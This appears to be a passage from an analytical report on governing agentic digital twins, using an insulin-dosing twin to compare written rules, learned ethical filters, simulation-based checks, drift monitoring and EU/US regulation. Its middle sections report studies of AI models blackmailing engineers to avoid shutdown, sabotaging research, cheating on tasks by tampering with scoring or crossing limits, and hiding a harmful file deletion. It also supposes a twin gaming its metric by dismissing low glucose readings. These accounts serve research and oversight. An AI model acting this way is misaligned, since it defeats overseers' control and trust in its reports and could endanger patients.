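All four experts were researchers or faculty in areas related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods. De Sanctis and colleagues recruited them by convenience sampling and did not interview patients, nurses or relatives, although Townsend and colleagues recommend consulting users, carers and advocacy groups. A diabetes nurse might well have noticed that the mealtime rule's exception for low glucose is oddly narrow. Feng and colleagues involved more professions, but they list no patients or carers among their rule writers either.

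Researchers can fix this fault in how they have used the method, because a patients' group can read a rule and object to it. Nobody can read a trained model's parameters in the same way, though patients could still judge a sample of its decisions.

### A learned ethical filter

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, replaced written rules with a learned filter for robot arms. The filter reads a short description of a task and estimates the probability p that the action is unsafe. It uses DistilBERT, a small language model, which they trained further on everyday descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It then calculates a risk score

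R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2v

where m is the larger of the two probabilities (safe and unsafe) and v is their variance. If R reaches a chosen threshold, the robot moves to a safe position instead of carrying out the task.

The formula is simpler than it looks. The probability that the action is safe is 1 − p, so all three terms depend only on p. R rises whenever p rises, so a threshold on R has the same effect as some threshold on p.

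| Correct label | Filter's verdict: acceptable | Filter's verdict: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unsafe | 419 | 866 |

The filter was right in about 73% of cases, compared with 54% for always answering "acceptable". It missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe cases, or about a third. It wrongly allowed more actions than it wrongly blocked, although Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe it as conservative. A lower threshold would catch more unsafe actions but also cause more false alarms.

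The training record is also worrying. The model's loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily, fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training examples but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on examples it had not trained on. The model was memorising its examples and becoming more confident in its mistakes on new cases, which learned judgement is meant to handle.

The robot tests were simulations based on task descriptions. A filter that reads only descriptions would do little for the glucose twin, because "raise the dose by one unit" reads the same whether the patient is about to eat or go for a run. But the robot tests are a weak test of learned judgement in general, since DistilBERT dates from 2019 and is far smaller than the models that now run agents.

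### Training that carries over to new situations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence for learned judgement. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, AI models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude, Anthropic's language model. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

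| Additional training | Average misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that reason about ethics | About 3% |
| The same approach with about three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% or less |

The last result is the most impressive because the training carried over to a different kind of situation. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself and can act through software tools. The training also needed only about one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of test-like scenarios. Its success depended on the quality of the explanations. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's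 written statement of how Claude should behave and why), the rate was 19%.

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on test-like scenarios improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. A company that trained its twin on the scenarios in its certification test could similarly get an excellent score without making the twin behave much better elsewhere, so an auditor should keep some scenarios secret.

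Anthropic ran these tests on its own older models, and the scenarios involve flagrant wrongs such as blackmail. The results are weaker evidence about cases where thoughtful people disagree, such as a patient who refuses insulin. A rate near zero in a few scenarios does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

The training also depended on written standards. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they first train on documents about different written specifications. People therefore still have to agree on the standards and write them down, but they can use ordinary prose and give reasons.

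### How often agents cheat

An agent that gives good ethical advice may still cut corners in its own work. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

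Cheating rates vary widely between models, and some are low. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures are not error rates for a digital twin, because a run is a whole task in a test environment, while the glucose twin makes a small decision every five minutes. But if a twin based on a language model planned the next day's dosing every night, it would cheat about three times a year at a rate of 0.8% per session, and about 15 times at 4.1%.

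The kind of failure is relevant even if the rates do not transfer. If the twin were scored on how much of the day the patient's recorded glucose stayed in the normal range, it could improve its score by dismissing low readings as sensor errors. Its forecasts would then look normal, and it could raise the dose without breaking E1. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such behaviour is a warning about higher-stakes settings. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This makes the argument plausible, but a test on a simulated patient would be better evidence about a medical twin.

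Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) bear more directly on written rules. AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the stated scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated in cybersecurity tests, and when researchers asked about it afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes one model that raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, and another that recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

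This is a problem for both written rules and learned judgement. Giving a learned agent a written rule does not guarantee that it will comply, which is one more reason to keep an enforcer outside the agent. Learned judgement is attractive mainly because an agent can recognise when a rule does not fit the case, but the same ability lets it find exceptions that suit its own goal.

### Combining rules and learning

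One promising approach has a language model draft rules, a logic tool check them, and people approve them. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* pairs language models with logical checks of this kind. The models might be most useful for suggesting concerns, since the logic tool can check only for gaps that someone has described. For example, a current model would probably list exercise, alcohol and illness as reasons to be careful with insulin, and the tool could then check whether the rules cover them.

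People might approve the drafts as carelessly as they approve an agent's commands. Showing them concrete cases alongside the rules would probably help. For example, designers could ask a patient whether the twin may raise the dose after it hears about a planned run. Most patients could answer without knowing any logic.

In another combination, a model judges each request against written documents. In *COMPASS* (Dessureault, Iliho Manzi and colleagues, 2026), a language model retrieves relevant texts and scores a request from 0 to 1 on ethics, legal compliance, energy use and national control over technology. The request goes ahead only if it reaches the threshold on all four. The explanations are easy to read, but Dessureault and colleagues had not yet compared the scores with human judgements, so there is little evidence that the ethical verdicts are right. The model also generates answers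 with some randomness, so the same request could pass once and fail the next time.

For the glucose twin, it seems safer to keep E1 and E2 as enforced rules and add a learned filter. The filter could flag an allowed action for a clinician to review, but could never permit a forbidden one. If it missed a concern, the patient would be no worse off than under the rules alone. False alarms would still be a problem. The robot-arm filter wrongly stopped about 22% of acceptable actions, and at that rate the 2,000 daily decisions for seven patients would produce over 400 unnecessary alerts.

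### What would favour each side

None of these studies compares written rules with a trained model on the same cases. To do so, researchers could finalize a set of rules and a model, then collect new situations from clinics. Patients, nurses and doctors would judge each situation before seeing what the rules or the model recommended. The researchers would count serious errors separately from minor ones and set aside cases where the human judges were divided.

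The evidence would favour rules if they led to fewer serious errors and needed fewer new exceptions each month. If clinics kept adding exceptions at the same rate, that would suggest the rules would never cover the work. Learned judgement would look better if the model agreed with the human judges about as often as they agreed with each other, including on cases unlike those it was trained on. That agreement would also have to hold after each round of retraining, and when a worse action would earn the model a higher score.

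The standard should be much higher for E1. A model that made no errors in 300 test cases could still have an error rate of 1%, which would mean almost three errors in the 288 decisions it makes each day. A proof can rule out such errors in the small component that enforces E1.

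## Whether guarantees survive errors in the model and changes in the world

A proof that the glucose twin obeys E1 holds even if every forecast is wrong. But how much the proof helps the patient depends on how closely the forecasts match the patient's body, both now and next year.

### Simulating an action before taking it

A twin already contains a model of its target system, so one proposal is to have it simulate each action before taking it. An enforcer blocks the action if the predicted outcome is bad. This way, nobody has to write a rule for every situation. For example, if the twin can read the patient's calendar and finds a run planned for six o'clock, it can simulate a larger dose, predict a low of 58 mg/dL during the run and decide against the dose, even though none of its rules mentions exercise.

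Winfield, Blum and Liu built an early system of this kind, called a consequence engine, for a small wheeled robot (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014). Dennis and colleagues later verified a model of it. The engine scores each simulated action for danger to the robot and anyone nearby. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into a hole. In the example below, a person is walking towards a hole.

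| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the lowest danger score for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, risking a collision to keep the person out of the hole.

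In the experiments, a second robot played the person, and the hole existed only in software. Every half-second, the engine simulated about 30 actions, each 10 seconds into the future. When the robot was alone, it always avoided the hole. With one person present, it always intercepted them in time. With two people heading for the hole from the same distance, it saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. In one of the failures, it tried to rescue both and reached neither. It succeeded largely when small accidental differences in position and timing broke the tie. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing whom to save, but they thought such a rule needed ethical grounds, not just engineering ones.

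In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues combined a consequence engine with formal verification. Their "ethical layer" first simulates the tasks that the robot's ordinary controller suggests. If all of them would leave the person too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could step into the person's path, which the layer also simulates. A decision module then compares the results using Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, which rank human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. The researchers chose these laws because they are familiar and easy to state, and do not recommend them as a real code of ethics.

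Five demonstrations used two humanoid robots, one of which again played the person. The ethical robot stayed away from a dangerous object when it wasn't needed there, approached it when ordered to, and abandoned an order when it had to stop the person from getting too close. The paper describes one representative trial of each demonstration, so it gives no failure rate.

They also proved that the decision module respects the order of the laws. With two tasks to choose between, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three tasks, they gave up after a week. They then added assumptions, for example that if task A is safer than B and B is safer than C, A is safer than C. This cut the search to about 1.7 million states, and each property took 64 to 76 hours to prove. They say one can show that an agent acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right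 thing in an unpredictable world.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) propose the same idea for AI systems in general in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, where they call it an "ethical digital twin". A simulation of the AI system receives live data and checks the system's decisions, so it can warn the system or its user before an unethical decision takes effect. The catalogue draws on 274 academic and industry sources, but Lu and colleagues describe this pattern without testing it. The robot experiments are therefore better evidence, but there are few of them. When Winfield, Michael and colleagues surveyed the field in *Machine Ethics*, they knew of only five demonstrations of ethical robots, all under constrained laboratory conditions.

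### When the simulation is wrong

The first consequence engine assumed that the other robot would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. The other robot actually wandered a little, but the engine restarted from updated positions twice a second, so the error shrank as the two robots approached each other. Bremner and colleagues also added a margin by setting the ethical layer's threshold at 1.5 metres from the dangerous object, though they counted a robot as in danger only within 1 metre. Their simulated travel times were somewhat off, so the robot met the "person" from the side instead of head-on, but it still arrived in time.

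Frequent correction works well for a robot that can change course a second later, but less well for insulin, which keeps lowering glucose for hours after the pump delivers it.

The same rescue problem shows how misleading a crude model can be. In the grid version that Dennis and colleagues verified, at least one of the two people always avoided the hole, and both escaped about 28% of the time. The physical robot saved nobody in about 42% of runs and both people in 9%. The grid robot could reach any square in a single step, and the people in the grid moved differently than in the physical runs. Someone who approved the physical robot based on the grid model would have expected it to save at least one person every time.

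A simple calculation shows what forecast error does to E1. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 15 mg/dL. If the forecast is F, the chance that the patient's glucose turns out to be below 70 is

Φ((70 − F) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The table also shows what happens if the typical error doubles, or if the forecasts become 15 mg/dL too high on average.

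| Forecast (mg/dL) | Chance of a value below 70 | If σ is 30 | If forecasts are 15 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 80 | 25% | 37% | 63% |
| 90 | 9% | 25% | 37% |
| 105 | 1% | 12% | 9% |

At a forecast of 80, E1 allows the twin to raise the dose, though there is about one chance in four that the patient's glucose will be below 70. To keep that chance to 1%, the designers would have to forbid increases when the forecast is below about 105, because 70 + 2.33 × 15 ≈ 105. Large errors may be more common in practice than a normal distribution predicts, in which case even 105 is too low. The last two columns show that the margin protects the patient only while the forecasts stay as accurate as they were when the designers chose it.

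Choosing among many simulated actions makes forecast errors more dangerous. Suppose the twin simulates 30 dosing plans that would all have the same real outcome, with independent forecast errors of the same size as before. The plan with the highest predicted glucose looks safest mostly because its error is the largest. On average, its forecast is about 31 mg/dL too high. A single model's errors for similar plans would be closely related, so the real effect would be smaller, but it would always make the chosen plan look safer than it is. The consequence engine also cannot choose an action it never simulated. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* notes that a later version on humanoid robots evaluated only a sample of the options.

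### Noticing that the twin has drifted

Drift is a gradual loss of fidelity, which can happen when the patient gains weight or starts a new medicine, or when the sensor ages. The twin can check for drift by comparing each forecast with the reading that follows.

How quickly this works depends on the size of the drift. If the average error shifts by b, and the operator wants a 90% chance of noticing with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the number of independent comparisons needed is about

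13 × (σ / b)²

With σ at 15, detecting a shift of 15 mg/dL takes 13 comparisons, and detecting a shift of 5 mg/dL takes 117. At one comparison every five minutes, that is about an hour for the large shift and ten hours for the small one. Detection would take longer in practice because consecutive errors tend to be similar, but a twin with a continuous sensor should still detect most sizeable shifts within days.

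However, this method cannot detect when the sensor starts reading 15 mg/dL too high, because the forecasts will come to agree with the readings and both will be wrong. Only a separate measurement, such as a finger-prick blood test, would reveal the error. At four tests a day, 13 comparisons take about three days and 117 take a month.

Lu and colleagues list several commercial tools for detecting drift, including one from Amazon that monitors deployed models for growing bias, but they do not report how much drift these tools miss or how often they raise false alarms. Bremner and colleagues describe a monitor that checks whether the world still behaves as a proof assumed and, if it does not, reports that the system is now operating in an unverified state. This is useful for a twin with a verified design, but the monitor can only check assumptions that somebody wrote down.

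### How well AI stand-ins match people

Fidelity is much harder to measure when a digital twin models a person's judgement. When a twin advises a clinician about an unconscious patient's wishes, no one can check its advice against the patient's own answer, so its accuracy has to be established beforehand on people who can still say what they want.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared 1,784 Americans with their digital twins. Each person had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, preferences and reasoning, and the researchers gave those answers to a language model, mainly GPT-4.1, so that it could respond as that person would. The people and their twins then answered the same new questions in 19 studies, which covered 164 outcomes such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job.

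They measured accuracy by dividing the average gap between the person's answer and the stand-in's by the width of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the stand-in answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also measured correlation, which shows how well the stand-ins capture differences between people.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
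|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy was 75%, but random answers score 63%. The hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing to the accuracy the model achieved with demographic details such as age, income and religion, and the small difference could easily be chance. The personal answers did improve the correlation, but at 0.2 it is still weak.

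Peng and colleagues found five ways in which the stand-ins distorted the people they represented:

- *Too little individuality.* The stand-ins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to the model's generic answers than to those of the people themselves.
- *Stereotyping.* Their answers were closer still to those of a model that had only the demographic facts.
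- *Uneven representation.* They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- *Ideological bias.* They trusted other people more, were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and saw online targeting as less of an intrusion.
- *Excessive rationality.* They knew facts that the people did not, and missed some well-known human inconsistencies unless the experiment was a famous one that the model had probably read about.

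These faults are serious in a medical stand-in. A patient may refuse insulin for a personal reason that few others share, and a model that tends to give generic answers would probably miss it. The stand-ins' tendency to favour technology is also a problem if the question is whether to let a machine override a refusal.

The study did not test decisions about medical treatment, and its models are about a year old. Newer ones may do better, although Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and still got their best overall result, a correlation of 0.23, from GPT-4.1. An earlier study reported a more encouraging result: stand-ins built from two-hour interviews predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own earlier answers. However, its data are not public, and some of its test questions may have overlapped with the interviews or the model's training data.

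### When the forecast changes the outcome

An agentic twin also changes its target system, and then judges its forecasts by data from the changed system. The theory of performative prediction describes this formally. Burr and colleagues apply it to a navigation app. Let θ be the app's settings, and D(θ) the traffic that results when drivers follow an app with those settings. The performative risk is the average loss on that traffic:

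PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The loss can be forecast error or any other cost. The settings appear twice in the formula, so the app can lower the risk either by predicting the existing traffic better or by steering drivers into a pattern on which its loss is low.

In Burr and colleagues' example, θ runs from 0, where everyone takes their usual route, to 1, where the app reroutes drivers aggressively. More rerouting shortens the average journey but makes journey times less predictable, because some drivers find a fast road and others get stuck in the jam that the rerouting created. If both average time and unpredictability count against a setting, the best θ is about 0.3. This figure comes from a toy model rather than from real traffic.

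They call 0.3 the stable point, but the lowest point of such a curve is more precisely the *optimal* setting, the one with the lowest cost once drivers have responded. A setting θₛ is *stable* if

θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ

An engineer who treats the traffic produced by θₛ as fixed and looks for better settings on that data will find none. They would conclude that the app needs no changes, even if a very different setting would have produced much better traffic.

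A self-fulfilling forecast can trap a city in one outcome when it might prefer another. In an invented example, a traffic twin forecasts 20 cyclists an hour on a road, so it gives them a short green light. The short light makes the road unpleasant to cycle on, so only 20 come. If the twin had forecast 200, it would have given them a long green light and 200 would have come. Either forecast would be exactly right. If performative risk counts only forecast error, it is already zero in both cases, so trying to lower it would not help. To find out which outcome is better, someone has to ask what the city wants from its roads.

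Burr and colleagues call this performative lock-in and argue that it gets stronger as people build around the twin's categories. In one example, a city's twin models floods but not heat. Investment and insurance follow the flood maps, and the resulting records make floods look like the right thing to have modelled. Their account is plausible, but it relies on illustrations, and they list long-term studies of real lock-in as future work.

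If the glucose twin's makers score it on forecast error, it could likewise look accurate by keeping the patient at a steady 200 mg/dL, which is easy to predict but harmful over the years.

A correct forecast can also look wrong once the twin acts on it. Suppose the twin forecasts a glucose level of 60 and cuts the insulin, and the patient's glucose stays at 95. The record now shows a forecast that was 35 too low. If an engineer retrains the model on many such records and leaves the insulin cuts out of the data, the model will learn that these situations are harmless and stop forecasting lows. The twin will then stop cutting the insulin, and the lows will come back. A drift monitor could raise false alarms for the same reason. Retraining and drift monitoring should both use forecasts based on the action the twin actually took, which means the twin has to forecast again after it changes its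 plan.

### Harm from twins that all obey their rules

A city or a hospital may contain many twins, each of which changes conditions for the others. In the notation above, the outcome is D(θ₁, …, θₙ), and no single operator controls it. Burr and colleagues cite research on electric cars that charge when electricity is cheapest. Charging this way is sensible for each car, but together the cars create a surge in demand that can destabilise the grid.

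In a hypothetical example, if 1,000 cars each draw 7 kilowatts and all start charging at midnight, demand jumps by 7 megawatts. If each car needs two hours and their charging is spread evenly over an eight-hour night, demand rises by only 1.75 megawatts. An inspector who examined any one charger would find nothing wrong in either case.

Twins can also react to one another in harmful ways. In Burr and colleagues' hypothetical example, one manufacturer's cars change lanes to avoid congestion. Another manufacturer's cars treat the lane changes as an obstruction and start avoiding a collision, and the city's buses slow down in response to the unusual traffic. Together they cause a traffic jam even though nothing is blocking the road. Burr and colleagues also cite a game theory result by António Góis and colleagues. When several predictors influence the same outcome, they can settle into a state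 where none of them gains by changing alone, and that state can be arbitrarily far from the best one for everybody.

E3 could fail this way in a hospital. Suppose 40 patients are refusing insulin, and a batch of faulty sensors makes their glucose twins all forecast danger at once. All 40 twins alert the same clinician within three minutes, and most of the patients get no help even though every twin did what it was required to do. A proof about one twin would not reveal this problem unless the model included the clinician's other patients.

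Burr and colleagues suggest rules for how twins interact, in addition to the rules for each twin. Such a rule could add a random delay before charging, which would spread out the midnight surge but make some drivers' cars finish slightly later. Lu and colleagues propose a "global-view auditor" that checks information from several systems for contradictions. This might have caught the cars that misclassified a lane change as an obstruction, but it would miss the chargers because they don't contradict each other. The auditor also needs data from every system it audits, so it could audit glucose twins only if every patient had consented to that use of their data.

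### What the remedies cost

Safety margins are the simplest remedy. Raising E1's threshold from 70 to 105 would protect the patient against ordinary forecast errors, but most of the increases it blocked would have been harmless. At a forecast of 90, about 91% of the blocked increases would have left the patient above 70. Blocking them would make the patient spend more time with high glucose, which is also harmful. Margins also take up physical space. Bremner and colleagues had to shrink the danger zone to half a metre and the threshold to 1 metre for their fifth demonstration, which added rules about how best to intercept the "person", because the arena measured only 3 metres by 2.5.

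A fallback controller takes over when the twin can no longer be trusted. For the insulin pump, this could be the background dose set by the doctor. Lu and colleagues describe a switch that turns off an AI component, and a mechanism that returns the system to its state before the AI's last decision. The second mechanism could restore a database but could not remove insulin already delivered, so the pump's fallback has to take over while there is still time for it to work. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and cutting the insulin takes 30 minutes to have any effect, glucose will fall another 60 mg/dL after the switch, so the fallback has to act at 130 to keep it from falling below 70. The earlier the fallback acts, the less the patient benefits from the twin. A human fallback also costs wages. Baidu's self-driving minibus, one of Lu and colleagues' examples, still carries a member of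 staff who can take over by braking.

Another option is to freeze the model so that the version in use is always the one engineers checked. Burr and colleagues think fixed models are easier to audit, and point out that a vehicle whose control software kept learning would need continuous recertification. But a frozen model cannot adapt as a patient changes. If its forecasts became 15 mg/dL too high, the 1% risk at a forecast of 105 would rise to 9%. Freezing also does not prevent performative effects, since a navigation app with fixed rules still shifts traffic.

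One compromise is to freeze the model that controls the pump and train a new one alongside it that only makes forecasts. Engineers would release the new model once its forecasts were better. This takes extra computing and delays improvements. It also tests the new model only on a patient whom the old model is treating, so engineers can't directly test how the new model's actions change its own data until after release. Lu and colleagues recommend releasing new versions to a small group of users first, which limits the harm if that test goes badly.

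Changes such as a new medicine, a new sensor or an alarm from the drift monitor should also trigger a fresh check, and may trigger a legal reassessment. For E1, the proof about the enforcer would still hold, but engineers would need new evidence about the forecasts. If the monitor tests for drift once a day with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will raise between three and four false alarms a year. If the patient stays on the background dose for three days each time, while finger-prick tests confirm that all is well, the patient will be without the twin for about 11 days a year. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but take longer to detect real drift.

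The other remedies all depend on independent measurement, because a margin, a fallback or a trigger based on a faulty sensor fails along with the sensor. Finger-prick tests are cheap but unpleasant, and patients tend to skip them. A second forecasting model is easier on the patient, but one trained on the same data as the first will probably make the same mistakes.

Lock-in is harder to measure, because data from the twin's usual behaviour cannot show what would have happened under a different policy. The city could give cyclists a long green light for three months, whatever the twin forecasts, and count how many come. Some drivers would wait longer, perhaps with no benefit. For insulin, the equivalent is a clinical trial in which some patients receive a different dosing policy. It would require their consent and a doctor who did not know which policy was better.

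## What the law requires of a deployed twin

Most of the methods above are voluntary unless a law requires them. The laws discussed here apply to many agentic digital twins because they cover medical devices, machines, personal data or AI systems in general. None was written specifically for such twins.

### Are general laws enough?

The argument for relying on general laws is that their definitions are already broad. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers machine-based systems with some autonomy that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, these outputs include decisions that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The glucose twin easily fits this definition. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that the Commission considers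 AI agents covered, even though the Act does not define them.

A special law would also have to define "digital twin", a label people apply to products as different as dashboards and chatbots that imitate the dead. A company could avoid the law by calling its product something else, even if the product could still give a patient a dangerous overdose of insulin.

The opposing argument is that a law can cover a twin and still require nothing specific about how it acts. In *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, the Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary at this stage". MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that these views raised doubts about whether agents always count as AI systems under the Act. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu argue that the way the Act sorts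 systems by risk relies too heavily on older product laws and so fails to adequately consider the risks specific to AI.

I think both sides are partly right, and how right depends on the duty in question.

### Which twins the AI Act treats as high-risk

The Act's main requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws cover and that needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because of its use, for example in employment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

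The term "safety component" is important for twins. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes from the term systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation or convenience, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

Suppose a city's twin retimes traffic signals to shorten journeys. If a fault could turn two crossing roads green at once, the twin is a safety component and probably high-risk. But if a separate hardware lock prevents this, the city could argue that the twin is not a safety component. A good enforcer might therefore take a twin out of the high-risk class. This is reasonable for collisions, but the Act's high-risk rules also protect fundamental rights. Without them, the Act would not require anyone to examine whether the twin gives some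 districts much longer waits than others.

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Even then, many older twins will be exempt. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A glucose twin that goes on sale in July 2028 could stay outside these rules for years, although medical-device law would still apply. The exemption gives makers a reason to avoid design changes, including some that would make the twin safer. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

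### Twins that run machines

A factory twin will mostly come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The July amendment removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

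Of the laws discussed here, the Machinery Regulation comes closest to imposing an express duty to limit a twin's actions during operation. If a machine's control system can change its own behaviour and operate with some autonomy, the makers must design that system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times.

General machinery law also covers some ethical problems with twins, though it cannot have been written with twins in mind. Its ergonomic principles for designers include avoiding a work rate set by the machine and avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. An inspector could apply the first principle to a twin that treats workers as "productivity units", and the second to a twin that an operator has to watch all night. This is good evidence for the general-law side, although someone has to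 notice that the principles apply and enforce them.

### Classifying the glucose twin

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems, which measure a patient and adjust treatment accordingly, in class III, its highest risk class. The glucose twin therefore needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Because it requires this assessment, the twin will also be high-risk under the AI Act. Under the July amendment, the Act's high-risk rules will still apply directly to medical devices.

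The US has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so the main regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA puts comparable software in class II, its middle risk class. In 2019 it created a category called "interoperable automated glycemic controller" for software that automatically adjusts insulin delivery using a connected sensor and pump. A maker can usually get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

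An agentic twin might not qualify for this route. If it planned doses with a large language model, the FDA could decide that the technology raised different questions of safety and require a fuller review. The FDA would base that decision on the design, regardless of whether the maker called it a twin.

### Evidence before the first dose

In the EU, the maker must give the notified body technical documentation, a risk analysis and a clinical evaluation. For a class III device, the evaluation normally includes a clinical investigation in patients unless existing data are sufficient. From August 2028, the notified body will check the device against the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure.

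The July amendment created a list of codes for the kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The EU has therefore recognised that assessing agents takes particular expertise, but the list adds no requirements for the agents themselves. The Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it could limit some of the AI Act's requirements in those cases, so the maker of the glucose twin cannot yet know exactly what it will have to show.

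The FDA's special controls for glucose controllers and the pumps they command are more specific. They require clinical data, secure communication between the devices, a stored record of critical events such as commands sent to the pump, and measures to keep treatment safe if the connection drops and comes back. These measures address the earlier example of a pump that loses contact just after the twin orders two units.

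Neither system requires formal verification. A proof that the twin obeys E1 would be useful evidence, but so would thorough testing. Regulators in both places would care much more about whether patients had fewer dangerous lows.

### Duties while the twin runs

EU device law requires the manufacturer of a class III device to collect performance data, update a safety report at least once a year and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. In the US, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred.

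From August 2028, the AI Act will also require the provider, the company that develops the twin or sells it under its own name, to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the twin's life. The twin must log events automatically, and the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the twin keeps learning, its design must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This rule covers some performative effects, but perhaps not an accurate forecast that keeps a city in a poor outcome.

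The provider must also monitor the twin after sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, this includes analysing how it interacts with other AI systems where relevant. The rule could apply to the 40 glucose twins that all alert the same clinician, but the provider might discover the problem only after patients had gone without help.

The Act's main provision on human oversight is *Article 14*. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override it and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". For an insulin pump, this presumably means returning to the background dose. They must also be able to stay aware of the danger of relying too much on the system. The article sets a standard for the design but no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors, and Anthropic's testers caught very few.

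Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) sets out the duty of a deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign competent and trained people to oversee it. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A clinic that runs the glucose twin is probably its deployer, but if a patient buys the twin directly and uses it at home, there may be no deployer.

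Recital 73 is the closest the Act comes to requiring an enforcer. It states that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in constraints that the system cannot override. An enforcer in front of the pump would fit this description, but a recital only helps courts interpret the articles and cannot create a duty by itself.

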